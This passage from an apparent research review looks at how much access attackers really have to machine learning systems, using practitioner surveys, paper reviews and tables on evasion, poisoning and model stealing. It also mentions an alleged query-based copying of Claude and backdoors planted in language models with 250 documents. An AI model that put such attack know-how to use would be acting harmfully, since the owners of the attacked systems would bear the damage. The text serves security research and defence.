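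| Knows the features | Cylance (R); services that listed each model's inputs (R) | Phishing pages, whose makers seem to have relied on guesses (A) |
| Knows the algorithm | Services that named the type of model (R); systems built on a public architecture | Google's service in 2016, which didn't name its algorithm (R) |
| Can read the training data | Public image collections and Wikipedia (R) | Proofpoint and Cylance, where the attack worked without the full training data (R) |
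| Can change the training data | Expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots (R) | Captions in the image collections, which the attacker couldn't change (R) |
| Can make many queries | Alleged copying of Claude (A); tests on a separate copy of Copilot (R) | Intrusion detectors; Facebook's spam detection, which tries to block such attacks early |
| Sees scores as well as decisions | Amazon and BigML (R); Proofpoint's message headers (R) | Facebook's delayed decisions, which combine several layers |
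| Faces a model that stays the same | Google's phishing detector, in part: an old technique still worked on one of its two classifiers (R) | Proofpoint's frequent updates; Claude, where the alleged copier adapted within a day (A) |
| Computes an optimised attack | Malware altered with the help of a surrogate (R) | Phishing pages and copied video streams, where simple changes were enough (A) |

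## Surveys of practitioners and reviews of research papers

Records of attacks leave out unnoticed attacks and systems that have never been attacked. Surveys can fill part of this gap because the people who run a system can say who may send it inputs, see its outputs or reach its training data, whether or not anyone has tried to abuse that access.

### What companies worry about

For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed the developer in charge of the models and the person responsible for security at each of 28 organisations, 18 of which had more than 1,000 employees. They chose organisations with fairly mature machine learning, and 22 of the 28 worked in sensitive fields such as finance, healthcare and cybersecurity. Only five organisations reported a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning, although this group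 should have known more about attacks than most companies did. Of the 25 that gave a clear answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their models. One security analyst called such attacks "futuristic" and worried more about phishing and ordinary malware.

Each organisation also named the attack that would hurt it most. Ten chose poisoning, six chose model stealing and only two chose adversarial examples. The published counts add up to 29, so one of them must be wrong. These answers show what the organisations feared, which may differ from what an attacker could do.

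*Machine Learning Security in Industry*, a survey led by Kathrin Grosse and Lukas Bieringer, is more relevant to the question of access. The researchers recruited 139 people through their own contacts and direct messages in online communities. Participants answered 32 questions anonymously and without pay. Twenty-four of them (17.3%) said that someone had circumvented an AI system at their organisation, but based on their descriptions, not all of these incidents were attacks on machine learning.

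| What the participant described | Participants |
|---|---|
| Evasion | 3 |
| Poisoning | 2 |
| Data breach, probably unrelated to machine learning | 6 |
| Other security incident, such as theft of computing power | 4 |
| Nothing specific enough to classify | 9 |

Two of the three evasion cases were image recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, and the participants doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose. In one of the poisoning cases, employees of a partner company who labelled the training data felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work. Unlike many outside poisoners, such insiders control the labels directly, and they can do damage without knowing anything about the algorithm.

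Another participant had watched users try out comments to see which triggered the company's abuse and spam filters. The users were querying a classifier much as Lowd and Meek's attacker does, except that they shared what they learned with each other.

Participants who dismissed an attack as irrelevant often said that outsiders lacked the access it required. This was the most common reason for dismissing poisoning (14 of 51 replies) and evasion (11 of 49). For model stealing, participants said in 7 of 40 replies that outsiders couldn't query the model, and in three that the company replaced its models so often that a copy would soon be worthless.

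### What outsiders can reach

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, asked practitioners directly about access. They recruited 271 unpaid participants between April and July 2023 through social media, LinkedIn, Slack communities and personal contacts, and 201 of them answered all 43 questions. Just over half of the participants worked at companies with models in production. Those with several projects answered for one of them.

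| Part of the system | Outsiders have access | Outsiders have no access |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 6.6% | 71.6% |
| Model | 7.7% | 75.5% |
| Inputs to the deployed model | 39.5% | 48.1% |
| Outputs | 49.1% | 37.0% |

The rows don't add up to 100% because some participants skipped a question or gave another answer. The most common combination, at 32.8%, let outsiders send inputs and see outputs but not access the model or its training data. Another 25.1% gave outsiders no access at all. In 7.4% of cases, outsiders could send inputs but not see outputs, so an attacker could do little except guess or transfer an attack from a surrogate model.

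White-box evasion requires access to both the model and its inputs. Only 4.1% of participants, about 11 people, reported this combination, while 34.6% reported the access needed for black-box evasion. An attacker may also have partial knowledge that fits neither category, because almost half of the participants (48.1%) fine-tuned a third-party model, which an attacker might also be able to obtain.

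#### Queries

Grosse and colleagues also compared the number of queries that participants allowed with the smallest number that published attacks needed. They took the attack figures from two earlier literature reviews.

| Number of queries | Participants who allowed it | Black-box evasion papers that needed it | Model-stealing papers that needed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 | 5 |
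| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 | 9 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 | 16 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 | 10 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – | – |

They conclude that researchers assume impractical numbers of queries, because most attacks need a number in the middle of the table's range and few systems have limits in that range. But an attack that needs 500 queries also works on a system that allows a million. More than half of the participants who allowed any queries allowed at least 1,000, which is enough for 10 of the 11 evasion attacks. The stronger objection to the researchers' assumptions is that over a third of participants allowed no queries.

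These limits are also hard to interpret. While 48.1% of participants said that outsiders couldn't send inputs, only 36.5% said the number of possible queries was zero, so some of the limits may apply to employees or clients. And a limit on each account does little to stop an attacker who uses thousands of accounts, as Anthropic says its competitors did.

#### Poisoned data

The gap between research and practice is clearer for poisoning. In an earlier review that Grosse and colleagues used, 13 of 16 poisoning papers studied attacks that altered 10–30% of the training data, and the other three studied attacks that altered more. Among the practitioners, 30.3% used no data from public sources and 20.4% took less than 10% of their data from public sources. At most 10.7% took 10–30% of their data from public sources, the same range that attacks altered in most of the papers.

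Even this comparison overstates the attacker's share, since an attacker would seldom control all of a company's public data. But attackers may not need such large shares, since Souly and colleagues later put backdoors into language models with just 250 documents.

### What practitioners may not know

Among participants who said outsiders can't reach their training data, at least 42% took some of their data from public sources, and 10% took more than three quarters of it from such sources. An attacker could change that data at its source, so these participants may be exposed even if they are right that outsiders can't reach the finished data set.

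Practitioners may also misjudge their exposure because they don't know about the attacks. *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021), an interview study, found that most participants lacked the understanding needed to secure machine learning systems in production. In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, people who said they knew about adversarial machine learning were more worried about individual attacks. They may have learned of real dangers, or they may have read about the subject because they were already worried.

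Grosse and colleagues found no link between what participants knew about AI security and how much access their systems gave to outsiders. They suggest that business models, applications or industries may explain the differences in access. If so, many of the restrictions aren't deliberate defences, and a company might remove them when it launches a new product.

The survey also lacks two details that matter a great deal to an attacker. Grosse and colleagues asked how secret the encoding of the inputs was, but couldn't use the answers because they clustered around the middle of the scale. They also planned to ask whether systems withheld confidence scores, but dropped the question because test participants found it too specific. Hidden features made the largest difference in Suciu and colleagues' malware experiment, and confidence scores reveal much more than labels, so two systems with identical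 answers in this survey could be very different to attack.

The participants were volunteers, and people are more likely to fill in a long questionnaire if the topic interests them. About three quarters of the participants worked for companies based in North America or Europe. Grosse and colleagues give a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, but this assumes a random sample, so it doesn't account for who chose to take part.

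They also didn't send the questionnaire to people who said they worked only with services such as ChatGPT, and they stopped collecting answers in July 2023. The percentages therefore don't represent the many products now built on hosted language models. A company that offers a public chat assistant has to let strangers query it and see the answers, while a supplier may hold the model's weights. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) returned to interviews with industry professionals, but its hypotheses concern their worries, training and company policies, not what outsiders can access.

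### What research papers assume

At a research seminar in July 2022, attendees from industry repeatedly told academics that "real attackers guess". This remark helped prompt Apruzzese and colleagues to review the literature as well as the phishing pages described earlier. They found 88 papers on adversarial machine learning among 1,549 papers from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of the 88, 78 considered only deep learning, although deployed systems such as Facebook's spam detection combine deep learning with simpler methods. Only three papers gave the cost of an attack or defence in dollars, and none counted the time people spent on the attack or defence.

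The review also shows why it is risky to count papers by the colour of the box. Apruzzese and colleagues quote five definitions that don't fit together:

| Paper | Label | What the attacker has |
|---|---|---|
| Co and colleagues | White-box | Architecture, parameters and training data |
| Shan and colleagues | White-box | Architecture and parameters, but not the training data |
| Hui and colleagues | Grey-box | Almost everything about the model except the training data |
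| Suya and colleagues | Black-box | Local models already trained for the same task |
| Co and colleagues | Black-box | No knowledge of the model and no surrogate data |

A tally of labels would count Shan's white-box attacker and Hui's grey-box attacker separately, although they know nearly the same things. It would count the two black-box attackers together, although only one of them can prepare a transfer attack.

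Results can be unrealistic even when the assumption about the attacker's access is realistic. According to *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks*, researchers have reported success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries, but these attacks work less well against commercial cloud services. The paper attributes this gap to several common mistakes in how researchers measure efficiency.

Other reviews examine whether anyone would want to carry out the published attacks. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) looked at cases that others had presented as real-world attacks, most of them from MITRE's catalogue. In some, the attack wouldn't achieve what a real attacker wanted. In others, academics had attacked a real product, but it wasn't clear who else would. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) also considers the most commonly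 studied adversarial examples no significant concern for deployed systems. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (May 2026) makes the same case for network intrusion detectors, arguing that the most practical attacks on them are blind changes that need neither queries nor knowledge of the model.

#### Rules without a motivating attacker

Gilmer and colleagues' complaint about "toy games" concerns what the attacker may change more than what it knows. In the defence papers they criticise, the attacker typically receives a random input and may alter it only slightly, often so slightly that a person wouldn't notice. Gilmer and colleagues set out looser rules that they think fit real attackers better. An attacker might have to preserve the content of a given input, as with a pirated film, or might be free to submit any input that doesn't look suspicious.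 A malware author can submit any program that still does its job.

Gilmer and colleagues ask researchers who study a set of rules for security reasons to give at least one convincing example of an attacker who would face those rules. Such examples can be hard to find. One of their own is a television advertisement with a hidden command that tells a voice assistant to buy something. Hiding the command matters only if somebody is in the room to hear the advertisement, and it works only if the assistant doesn't then confirm the purchase aloud. They admit that real assistants may not meet these conditions.

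They exempt some earlier research on spam, malware and network intrusion from their criticism because it started from real attackers. A more realistic assumption about the attacker's knowledge wouldn't be enough to fix the papers they do criticise. Limiting an attacker to 100 queries doesn't make it more realistic if it still has to make invisible changes for no apparent reason.

#### Common knowledge

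Reviews of the game-theoretic literature object instead to the assumption of common knowledge. *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) reviews the successors to Dalvi and colleagues' game and concludes that none has overcome its "unrealistic common knowledge assumptions", though it acknowledges the Bayesian game of Großhans and colleagues as an attempt to do so. *Adversarial Machine Learning: Bayesian Perspectives* proposes adversarial risk analysis as a way to avoid assuming common knowledge.

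The verdict is fair for most of the single-round games but too broad for repeated ones. In Dong and colleagues' model, for example, the learner is not given the spammers' costs at the start and can still do well over many rounds.

The learner in these games is also much better informed than the typical company, because it knows the attacker's options, although critics usually concentrate on how much the attacker knows. None of the practitioner surveys asked about game theory, but most of the organisations that Kumar and colleagues interviewed had no working knowledge of the attacks, and many security analysts expected popular software libraries to resist them.

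### The case for studying rare and future attackers

Researchers can reply that security work should prepare for the worst case and for attacks that don't exist yet. Gilmer and colleagues partly agree. They want researchers to consider hypothetical threats but to favor situations that resemble real ones.

The reply is strongest when rare access leads to great harm. Suppose that, of 1,000 systems, 40 let outsiders see the model and 350 only let them send queries. If a successful attack costs the owner $1 million in the first group and $50,000 in the second, one successful attack on each system would cost owners $40 million and $17.5 million respectively. A survey that counts systems would make the first group look unimportant. The 4.1% figure for white-box access has this weakness, because it counts a hospital's diagnostic system and a shop's recommendation system once each.

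It also holds when an attacker could plausibly gain the knowledge during the system's lifetime, as Kerckhoffs's principle assumes. Developers have more reason to prepare for this if they can't quickly replace their model than if they retrain it every day. A developer who claims that a defence withstands the worst case needs to test it against a worst-case attacker, however rare such attackers may be.

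The reply is weaker when it is used to defend assumptions about what the attacker controls. An attacker might steal a list of features, but that wouldn't let it rewrite 30% of a private training set. Researchers who assume such control need to explain how the attacker would get it. The reply also fails where full knowledge isn't the worst case, as in games where an uninformed attacker can harm the learner more than an informed one.

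Even where the reply holds, a company can't use it to decide what to fix first. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that defences that work only against attackers with limited knowledge are still valuable, because such attackers are more common. A company whose filter fails against simple guesses would gain little from a defence against gradient-based attacks. But a company can no longer assume attackers are uninformed once it has published its model's weights.
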